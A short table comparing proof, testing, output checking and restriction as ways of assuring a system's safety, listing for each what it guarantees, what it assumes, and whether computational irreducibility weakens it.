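| Method | What it assures | What it assumes | Does irreducibility weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The system meets a specification for every input covered | The specification is right, and the proof's assumptions about hardware and surroundings hold | Yes, if the property depends on the details of the trajectory |
| Testing | The failure rate is probably below a stated limit | The trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the tests resemble real use | Slightly, because testers can't skip ahead to late failures |
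| Output checking | A particular answer meets a stated standard | The checker works, and the standard is the intended one | No, but many answers have no reliable checker |
| Restriction | The system can't take certain actions, or probably lacks certain abilities | The limits hold and cover the ways it could do harm | Not for enforced limits on actions, but harm from combinations of permitted actions may be hard to foresee |
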